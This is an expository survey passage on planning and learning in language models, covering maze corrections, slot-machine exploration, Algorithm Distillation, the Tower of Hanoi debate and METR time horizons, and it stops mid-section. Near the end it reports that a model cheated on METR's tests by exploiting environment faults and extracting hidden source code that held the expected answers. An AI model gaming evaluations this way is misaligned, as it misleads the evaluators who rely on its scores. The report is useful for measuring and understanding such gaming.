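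The comparison with retrieved solutions is somewhat unfair, though. According to an appendix, the retrieval program picked solved problems with a similar distance between start and goal, so their routes could run through a completely different part of the grid. The program format alone raised success from 0% to 33%, before any corrections. The 2,000 characters also exclude the complete example runs in the prompt. The best evidence for the corrections is therefore the rise from 33% to 89% within the same format, which is much too large to be chance.

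It's less clear whether the model learned the rules or the map. Each correction is about a particular square, so it is most useful if the walls stay in the same place from one problem to the next. The paper isn't consistent about whether they do. According to an appendix, the doorway moves between instances of the two-room grid. But in a sample prompt for the 10×10 maze, the square (7, 2) has the same three exits in two different problems, which suggests that those problems share a maze.

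The results without a map support the same conclusion. When Kumar and Cohen left the map out of the prompt, corrections still raised the share of valid plans on the 8×8 grid from 19% to 73%, so the corrections must have conveyed much of the layout. In the 10×10 maze, the model given corrections even wrote more valid plans without the map than with it (57% against 40%). The model did learn in context, but learning where the walls are is different from learning to plan a route around them.

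Some of the benefit seems to carry over to new layouts. An appendix reports that corrections from 10×10 mazes raised success on 15×15 mazes from 9% to 49%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the paper gives the peak success rate on the smaller mazes as 39% in the main text but 57% in the appendix.

The gains were smaller in the harder domains. Each cell in this table gives the share of valid plans, then the share of successful ones.

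| Domain | No corrections | Corrections from 60 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Two-room grid, 8×8 | 40% / 33% | 89% / 89% |
| Maze, 10×10 | 20% / 16% | 40% / 21% |
| Sokoban layouts without boxes | 21% / 17% | 63% / 49% |
| Sokoban with one box | 19% / 13% | 46% / 20% |
| Blocksworld, five blocks | 50% / 48% | 68% / 66% |

In Sokoban with a box, more than half of the valid plans still failed. A correction can show that a push is legal, but not that it will leave the box stuck in a corner three moves later. Giving whole solutions instead of corrections worked nearly as well, with 15% success, and the gap of five problems in a hundred could easily be chance. Kumar and Cohen found that the share of valid plans that ran into a trap fell from 50% to 10% after 210 training problems, but they measured this on layouts without boxes, where a badly placed box can't be the trap.

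Almost every valid plan succeeded in Blocksworld, an apparent exception, but an appendix shows that the prompt spelled out the usual strategy of moving the blocks to the table first. The model only had to follow that strategy using legal moves.

Three other models also improved on the maze when each learned from its own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the most, from 10% to 76%. Like DeepSeek V3, all three had been post-trained.

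In these experiments, the model learns from feedback in its prompt, but that feedback comes from outside the model. Kumar and Cohen tested how accurate the corrections have to be, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the maze. It solved 55% of problems when the corrections were accurate and 35% when half the corrections were randomly corrupted. It also solved 35% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the corrections instead of the oracle, though a simulator still located the first mistake. Less reliable corrections are therefore usable, but nobody has removed the external error detection.

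### Five slot machines

An oracle gives the right answer after a mistake, but in many tasks the agent sees only the result of the option it tried. It therefore sometimes has to pick an option that looks worse to learn more about it. Researchers call this exploration, and the standard test for it is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses bandit problems with five slot machines. One machine pays 1 on 60% of plays and the others pay 1 on 40%, and all other plays pay 0. The player doesn't know which machine is which.

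The greedy strategy plays every machine once and then always picks the one with the best average so far. The best machine pays nothing on its first play 40% of the time, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four pays out on its first play. When both happen, the greedy strategy never returns to the best machine, because that machine's average is zero and some other machine's average will always be above zero. For this reason alone, the strategy fails in about 35% of games.

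Better algorithms give some credit to machines they know little about. A common version of one of them, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), picks the machine $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the machine's average payout so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of plays. Suppose one machine has paid out 10 times in 20 plays and another has paid nothing in 2. Their scores are about 1.06 and 1.76, so UCB tries the second machine again. Thompson sampling, another standard method, draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from what it has seen and plays the machine with the highest draw.

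Krishnamurthy and colleagues described the game in a prompt, added the history of plays and payouts, and asked the model for its next choice. They varied five features of the prompt, which gave 32 designs:

- The story was about pressing buttons or about showing advertisements.
- The instructions were neutral or hinted at the need to explore.
- The history was a raw list of plays or a summary with each machine's count and average.
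- The model named one machine or gave a probability for each.
- The model answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, mostly in games of 100 rounds. Payouts are noisy, so total winnings are a poor measure of play after so few rounds. They instead looked for two signs of trouble: games in which the player never chose the best machine in the second half, and games in which it kept spreading its choices evenly without settling on one. The last column below measures evenness by how often the player chose its least-used machine, scaled so that 1 means it used all five equally.

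| Player | Best machine never chosen in second half | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and chain of thought | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 often settled on one machine early. It did very well in some games because it happened to settle on the best machine, and its median winnings were higher than Thompson sampling's. But when the researchers extended the games to 500 rounds, it neglected the best machine in more than 60% of them, and its average winnings fell well behind. The versions that answered with probabilities avoided this, but kept playing bad machines until the end.

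Only the combination in the last row passed both tests. It used a hint to explore, a summary of the history prepared by a program, and a chain of thought that the prompt requested twice. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could explore if a prompt was designed carefully enough. They also saw a problem with tasks more complicated than five slot machines, because it isn't obvious how a program should summarise their history.

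The evidence that the summary was essential is weaker than this suggests. In a follow-up with 200 rounds and 40 games, the model neglected the best machine in 12% of games with the raw history and 3% with the summary. These percentages amount to about five games and one game, so the difference could be due to chance. The broader result is better supported, since dozens of combinations of model and prompt failed, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4.

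*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also found that GPT-4 explored much better when the instructions told it to. Without that instruction, it often committed early to a poor option, and it had trouble when the payout rates were only 20 points apart. Both papers studied GPT-4, which is now an old model. A reasoning model can work out the averages in its chain of thought, so it may not need the summary, but accurate averages won't help if its reasoning doesn't account for why a machine that looks bad may be worth trying again.

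### Letting a program compare the options

Another way to learn from rewards in the prompt is to have the model predict the result of each action and have a program choose which action to take. Brooks, Walls and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (2023). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policy iteration alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and changing it to select the better actions.

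In their version, a program stores everything that has happened so far. To choose an action in state $s$, it goes through the possible actions one at a time. For each action $a$, it gives the model examples of past transitions and asks for the likely reward and next state. Next it shows the model recent behaviour and asks which action would probably follow. It repeats these predictions until the imagined attempt ends, then adds up the predicted rewards:

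$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\hat{r}_0+\gamma\hat{r}_1+\gamma^2\hat{r}_2+\cdots$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program takes the action with the highest total and stores the real result.

In a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end, the agent's first attempts are random. Once one of them reaches the reward, the model starts predicting a reward for moving right from the last square, and the agent chooses that move whenever it gets there. The stored behaviour near the end of the corridor is soon good. Because the model imitates recent behaviour, simulated attempts that start further back then begin to reach the reward too. The improvement spreads back along the corridor without any change to the model's weights.

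Brooks and colleagues used Codex on small artificial tasks. A program compared the model's predictions, so the experiment shows that a frozen model can act as a simulator inside a planning method. It doesn't show that the model would plan if someone gave it only the same history and asked for a move.

### Transformers trained on learning histories

A transformer can also learn to handle both parts, if somebody trains it to. Algorithm Distillation starts with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves at a task by updating a network's weights. Researchers run it on many related tasks and record everything, from its clumsy first attempts to its competent last ones. They then train a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, describe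 a training loss that amounts, for one recorded history, to

$$-\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the transformer gives to the algorithm's actual action $a_t$ at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the history before that step, and $o_t$ is what the agent observes. Training lowers the total over all the recorded histories. The history has to cover several attempts at the task, because the algorithm hardly improves within a single attempt and the transformer would only learn to copy a fixed level of skill. From several attempts, the transformer can learn to predict how the algorithm improves. On a new task, it continues that pattern and gets better as its context fills up, while its weights stay frozen.

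A common test is Darkroom, a 9×9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts in the centre, sees only its own position and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. A good learner searches the grid in its first attempts and then goes straight to the goal in every later one. The researchers train on 90% of the 81 possible goals and test on the rest.

The transformer also copies the algorithm's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually change their behaviour gradually, partly to keep training stable, so an algorithm that has found the goal once may still miss it in many later attempts. A transformer trained on that record will tend to do the same. To address this, Son and colleagues trained the transformer to predict the results of actions as well. Its loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{Im}+\lambda\mathcal{L}_{Dyn}$, where the first term covers imitation, the second covers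 predictions of the next observation and of present and future reward, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Before each step, the agent considers several actions, predicts where each would lead, and extends the most promising paths. It ranks each path by the rewards predicted along the way plus the reward predicted to follow, takes the first step of the best one, and plans again from the new position. Once the agent has found the goal, it can predict a reward there and head for it immediately, even though the algorithm it learned from would have wandered for longer.

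This version did better than plain imitation on Darkroom and two variants of it. When Son and colleagues trained the transformer to make the predictions but didn't let it plan with them, it did about as well as plain imitation, so the gain came from planning and not from the extra training. They also tested simulated robot arms, where each new task is the same job with the objects and the goal in different places. The table gives success rates with and without planning for Algorithm Distillation and for IDT, a related method that predicts high-level decisions first.

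| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 86% | 88% | 96% | 67% | 73% |
| with planning | 84% | 87% | 97% | 71% | 83% |
| IDT | 100% | 94% | 95% | 96% | 76% |
| with planning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Planning helped most on the peg task and made little difference to Algorithm Distillation on the first three tasks. It couldn't make up for poor training histories. When the histories came from a different source algorithm, which the researchers hadn't tuned for these tasks, IDT succeeded on 17% of pick-and-place tests without planning and 20% with it.

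These transformers learn from reward in context because they were trained on examples of such learning. They show that the architecture can do this, but not that a model trained on ordinary text learns to. The training tasks also closely resembled the test tasks. A language model that plays slot machines from a prompt has a harder task, since it has to recognise from a description that it should experiment.

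### Unfamiliar rules in a long context

The tasks so far have simple rules, and the model's difficulty is in applying them or discovering a few hidden facts. Real work more often involves long documents full of rules that a model has never seen. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test how well models learn from such material. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts with invented, altered or very obscure content, such as the law of a fictional country, a new programming language or the manual for an unfamiliar product. The 1,899 tasks require information from the context, and a model that attempted them without it solved fewer than 1%.

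In February 2026, GPT-5.1 did best of ten reasoning models, solving 23.7% of the tasks with the context. Claude Opus 4.5 was second at 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since then, so these scores don't show the limit of current models.

The scoring is also strict. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. This is a rough illustration, since real mistakes aren't independent, but a score of 23.7% is compatible with answers that are mostly right. Another language model grades the answers, and human reviewers agreed with it in over 90% of a sample of 100 answers.

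In one task, the context documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro identified the function as undocumented, refused to use it and proposed a safer procedure. But it left out the mandatory airspace request and didn't enter the drone's number or the destination. The answer met two of the four criteria, but the plan wouldn't have worked, much like the household plans that readers found sensible but that failed in the simulator.

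Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning setting from low to high increased the share of tasks it solved only from 21.2% to 23.7%. The model ignored something in the context in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62%, and many answers had both errors. Scores also fell as the input got longer.

The models did worst, averaging about 12%, on tasks that required them to work out a law from experimental data or reason about a simulated environment. They scored about six points higher on the other tasks, where the context stated the rules or procedures outright. The maze and the slot machines differ in the same way, since corrections in the maze prompt state which moves are legal, but the model has to work out which slot machine is best from a list of payouts.

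## Running sums and the Tower of Hanoi: carrying out a plan over many steps

When a prompt gives the steps as well as the rules, a model only has to carry them out, but this gets harder as the number of steps grows. Language models can fail even when each step is trivial, and researchers have sometimes mistaken such failures for an inability to plan.

### Step accuracy and task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the model completes $t$ of them without a mistake with probability $p^t$. This falls to one half when

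$$p^t=0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length at which the model still succeeds four times out of five.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $t$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that short tests understate progress. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step test score but makes the feasible task ten times longer.

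The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. (Tong and colleagues' bound for chained tasks doesn't need independence.) Real mistakes tend to cluster. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half, its average step accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 62% of 69-step tasks instead of the 50% the formula predicts.

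### A running total with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues then measured execution separately from planning. Their prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total so far. The words serve as the plan, because they determine what to look up and when, and the dictionary supplies all the facts. In this invented example, "river" is 58, "chair" is −42 and "apple" is 17:

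| Turn | Word | Correct total | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | river | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | chair | 16 | 26 |
| 3 | apple | 33 | 43 |

The model makes one mistake, at turn 2. Its last answer is the wrong total, but the last addition is right, since 26 plus 17 is 43. Sinha and colleagues therefore use two scores. Turn accuracy is the share of updates that are right given the model's previous answer, and task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far.

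Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to do this task without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 steps to drop that far, so its accuracy per step must have fallen soon after the start.

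Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though they did only slightly better than smaller ones on the first turn. This is a little surprising, because a larger model's extra knowledge shouldn't help when the prompt provides every fact. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may have redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel out. They tried to imitate this by combining several answers from the same model, but that didn't produce the same gains.

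### A model's own mistakes as examples

Turn accuracy kept falling as the runs went on. The cause might be the growing context or the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

With a completely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. Larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. But as the researchers put more errors into the history, accuracy fell steadily, and using a larger model did not prevent the decline. They call this effect self-conditioning. It resembles learning from demonstrations, since a model that continues the pattern in its context will also continue a pattern of wrong sums.

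Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B lasted fewer than 15 turns, though. Task accuracy counts only runs without a mistake, and in those runs the context contains none of the model's own errors. Task accuracy must therefore fall because the context grows or because some runs are harder than others. Self-conditioning matters more where an agent can continue after a mistake, as in most practical work. Sinha and colleagues report that it is also a significant problem in ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments, and in two other agent benchmarks.

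Neither prompting for a chain of thought nor asking the model to check its answers removed the effect. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, and in the reasoning that remained they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models without reasoning, so some of the improvement may come from a cleaner context rather than the training.

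Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Another test gave many words at once and measured the longest list that a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models, couldn't get past six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, could sum more than 100.

| Reasoning model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
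|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.99%. However, it isn't quite evidence of 2,176 steps in strict sequence, because a model can add numbers in any order and combine partial sums. Someone rearranging jars can't do this, since each position depends on the last move. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long practical jobs.

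### The Tower of Hanoi

The steps in the Tower of Hanoi must follow a stricter order. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to the third peg. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and it cannot go on a smaller one.

To move $n$ disks, a player first moves the upper $n-1$ to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the $n-1$ disks back on top of it. If $M_n$ is the smallest number of moves, then

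$$M_n=2M_{n-1}+1,\quad M_1=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M_n=2^n-1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list, which didn't have to be the shortest solution. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The models started to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more their accuracy was close to zero. They also wrote less reasoning on puzzles harder than this, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve planning problems.

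The step formula predicts part of the sharp collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if the error rate per move is constant, adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles. Squaring that gives about 3% for nine disks, or less than one expected success in the 25 attempts at each size.

The position of the first mistake doesn't fit a constant error rate per move, though. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40. At that rate, a model would make a mistake in roughly half of its 31-move solutions for five disks, but Claude almost never did. Claude also failed before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it got through more than 100 moves with ten. The models were apparently less accurate per move on larger puzzles, possibly because they reasoned less.

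In one trial, the prompt included the algorithm, so the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a procedure should be much easier than discovering one.

Sinha and colleagues argue instead that the models presumably knew the procedure already, since their first moves were right for a long stretch, so giving it to them didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. This is a fair answer to the claim that the result is specific to a famous puzzle. But if models fail even when the prompt gives them the algorithm, poor execution must be part of the cause, and their scores without the algorithm can't show how well they plan.

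### Output limits, impossible puzzles and a program instead of a list

Critics also argued that the models had run out of tokens. This is true for large puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and each move contains three numbers, so the list alone would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. The prompt also told the models to include complete move lists in their reasoning as well as in the answer. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse because, as they point out, the failures begin at 100 to 200 moves, far inside the limit, and the first wrong move comes well before the end.

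They also repeated the test with R1 always choosing the most probable token, to check whether random sampling had caused the mistakes. R1 failed slightly sooner, which rules out sampling as the main cause. But even without sampling, a model can have a small chance of misreading the position at each move.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to scoring models on a written list of moves. In a preliminary test, it asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, so it is hard to argue that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. But the result is weak evidence of planning, because the recursive program is a standard exercise that must have appeared many times in their training data. The computer running the program would also carry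 out the 32,767 moves instead of the model.

The same reply points out that a long solution isn't necessarily hard, because in the Tower of Hanoi a simple rule settles each move. That seems right, but it makes another of Shojaee and colleagues' results look worse for the models. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle takes only 11 crossings with three pairs, but Claude made its first mistake by about the fourth, even though it could carry out 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly. Small errors building up over a long run can't explain a mistake that early.

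*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the original River Crossing tests included puzzles with no solution, so a model failed whatever it answered. Shojaee and colleagues have withdrawn the puzzles with six or more pairs, which were unsolvable because the boat was too small. The failures with three pairs still count, since that puzzle has a solution. They suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are probably rare on the web, so the models had less to remember. The models may therefore never have had a procedure for River Crossing, whereas for the Tower of Hanoi they had one but made mistakes carrying it out.

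### A million moves, one call at a time

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a model could average only about one mistake per 1.5 million moves. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved this puzzle without a wrong move by using separate model calls for each step and repeating each call several times.

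1. A program gives the model the current position and asks for only the next move and the position that follows.
2. It throws out answers that show signs of confusion, such as a faulty format. The researchers call this red-flagging.
3. It repeats the question until one answer has a lead of three votes over the others.
4. The winning answer becomes the starting point for the next call.

If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree with each other, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole solution is then about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would have a 50% chance of making an error by move 693. Meyerson and colleagues also got a perfect run with a looser rule, in which the first answer to get three votes won.

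Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting barely helped when a model summed a long list in one turn, probably because the vote came after all the steps, when most runs might already contain an error. Meyerson and colleagues' system voted on each move, which stopped an error before it could affect the next one. The short prompts also kept old mistakes out of the context, so the model could not self-condition on them.

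Voting can't fix a mistake that the model makes consistently, because the wrong answer wins. A few moves needed many more votes than the rest, which suggests that some positions were harder for the model. Red-flagging was meant to limit consistent mistakes, on the theory that answers with visible faults are also more likely to be wrong in content.

People did essentially all the planning in this experiment. They split the job into single moves, decided what each call would see, and put a rule for choosing the next move in the prompt. For an even number of disks, the rule is to move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle on every other turn, and to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk on the turns in between. A model following this rule only has to read the position, apply the rule and write down the result, without considering what the move leads to.

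The achievement is still considerable because it shows that a task can be completed reliably even when its individual steps are unreliable. To use the method on other tasks, however, someone has to know how to divide them into steps that a model usually gets right. The votes also have to be comparable. If ten programmers fix the same bug in ten different ways that all work, each fix gets only one vote.

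### METR's time horizons

A software project doesn't divide neatly into steps, so researchers need another measure of length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time that a human expert would take. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which the model should succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve of the form

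$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln h)}}$$

where $h$ is the human time for the task, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the model's results. The horizon is the value of $h$ at which the probability is one half, $e^{a/b}$. The curve makes no assumption about independent steps, and a task that takes a person ten hours may take the model much less.

METR's estimates have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the confidence interval for the last estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability.

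Claude Mythos Preview, a later model from the same company, got a value of "at least 16 hours". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. In its January 2026 description of the task suite, METR (2026) reported measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others.

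Cheating made an estimate from June 2026 even more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving those attempts out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

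METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results where success depends on judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

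The horizons also seem to overstate what agents can do in ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data of this kind to argue that benchmarks and forecasts based on them greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks agents can complete.

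He is probably right about the direction, but the size of the gap is hard to judge because OpenAI's estimates and METR's tests use different tasks and different criteria for success. OpenAI's figures also range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Hours therefore measure difficulty no better than moves do, since a short job can be harder than a long one.

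All these agents are post-trained, so their results don't show what pretraining alone can do. METR also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct-style program, where an agent can repair its mistakes, which the step formula rules out. Written reasoning also makes a large difference. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that without it, models like GPT-5.5 have a 50% horizon of about three minutes, though on a different set of tasks from METR's. With tools, an agent can avoid long execution. To move 20 disks, it can write and run a short program that generates the million or so moves.

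## Star-shaped graphs: what next-token training teaches about looking ahead

A model can have a plan and still lose track of which step it is on. Some critics make the stronger claim that a model trained to predict the next token can't learn to plan, because training scores it on only one token at a time.

A common version of this argument is that even a model with a low error rate per token will probably make a mistake somewhere in a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this is a failure of execution, since such a model still predicts the right next step nearly every time. They are just as critical of the usual defence of next-token prediction. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ is a product of next-token probabilities:

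$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n\mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i\mid p,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

A perfect next-token predictor of an expert's plans would therefore generate plans as good as the expert's, but the equation doesn't show that training will produce such a predictor.

### What the training objective rewards

The next-token objective scores one token, but it doesn't restrict the computation behind the prediction. The forum essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives the example of chess, where working out how the opponent could reply several moves later helps predict a strong player's next move. Even a score for a single token rewards looking ahead in this case, because it improves the prediction.

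Transformers also have a less obvious incentive to prepare for later tokens, which comes from how training changes the weights. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to lower the prediction error. Suppose a model makes a poor prediction at token 50 of a text:

1. To make that prediction, the model used attention to read vectors from earlier positions, including token 10.
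2. The gradient runs back through this attention step and shows how a different vector at token 10 would have reduced the error at token 50.
3. Training then adjusts the weights that produced the vector at token 10, even if the prediction made there was already perfect.

Early positions therefore receive a training signal from every later token that attends to them. Because a model can do only limited computation at each position, it may give up a little accuracy on an easy token to prepare for a hard one. As evidence, the essay cites research showing that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower, such as its location, as soon as the name appears, even if those facts only become useful much later.

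However, pretraining doesn't reward steering, because the training text is already written and a model gains nothing by choosing a token that would make the rest easier to predict. A comment on the essay illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers. A model that has to write the tenth number, 55, and then the eleventh could write 55.0000000000034, storing the ninth number in the decimals to make the next sum easier. Training would remove the extra digits, because they make the first answer wrong and the next prediction starts from the true text.

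A base model therefore learns to predict what a writer would choose, and it is never rewarded for the consequences of its own choices. If the writer was planning, good predictions may still require the model to represent the plan. The separation between predicting choices and being rewarded for their consequences is less clean when the training data includes text by other models, as the essay notes, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards results.

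### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In the Eiffel Tower example, knowing that the tower is in Paris may also help the model predict the very next word, in which case it hasn't prepared anything specially for later words. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this kind of useful by-product "breadcrumbs". They use "pre-caching" for information that a model computes for later tokens even though it is irrelevant to the current one.

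To measure the difference, they separate the gradient into parts. Let $\theta_i$ be the copy of the weights that the model uses at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ the prediction error at position $j$. Since all the copies are the same weights $\theta$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. Only the terms with $j>i$ encourage pre-caching, by making earlier positions more useful to later ones. Wu and colleagues trained some models without the $j>i$ terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier vectors, but training never shapes those vectors for later use. If it does as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

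The first test was an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, the model repeats the number. If it is on, the model has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but computing one at each position and storing it is easy.

With the switch on 1% of the time, more than 90% of the stored sines would never be needed. An ordinary two-layer transformer still learned to compute them, with an error of 0.096. The myopic version had an error of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. So transformers can learn to pre-cache, even when the information is rarely useful.

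On ordinary text, the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's design on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model's loss was 3.28 and the myopic model's was 3.40, where lower is better. A model that could see only the latest token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of what the ordinary model used from earlier positions, at this small size, was therefore breadcrumbs. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one near the beginning of a text, because it could spend all its computation on the next token, but it soon fell behind.

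Pre-caching became more important in larger models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training did more harm as size increased, and Wu and colleagues call the effect non-negligible for the largest. All the Pythia models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the gap may partly reflect how well each model adapted to the new training. The essay describes a similar trend in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures and calls the experiments preliminary. The direction of the trend seems right, though all these models are tiny by current standards.

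Storing a sine for later isn't planning, because the model doesn't choose anything. A better test of planning would include a token whose correct value depends on the tokens after it.

### A star with three arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle in which the first step depends on the last. A star graph has a central node and $d$ arms of equal length. Here is an invented example with three arms and random numbers as labels:

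```
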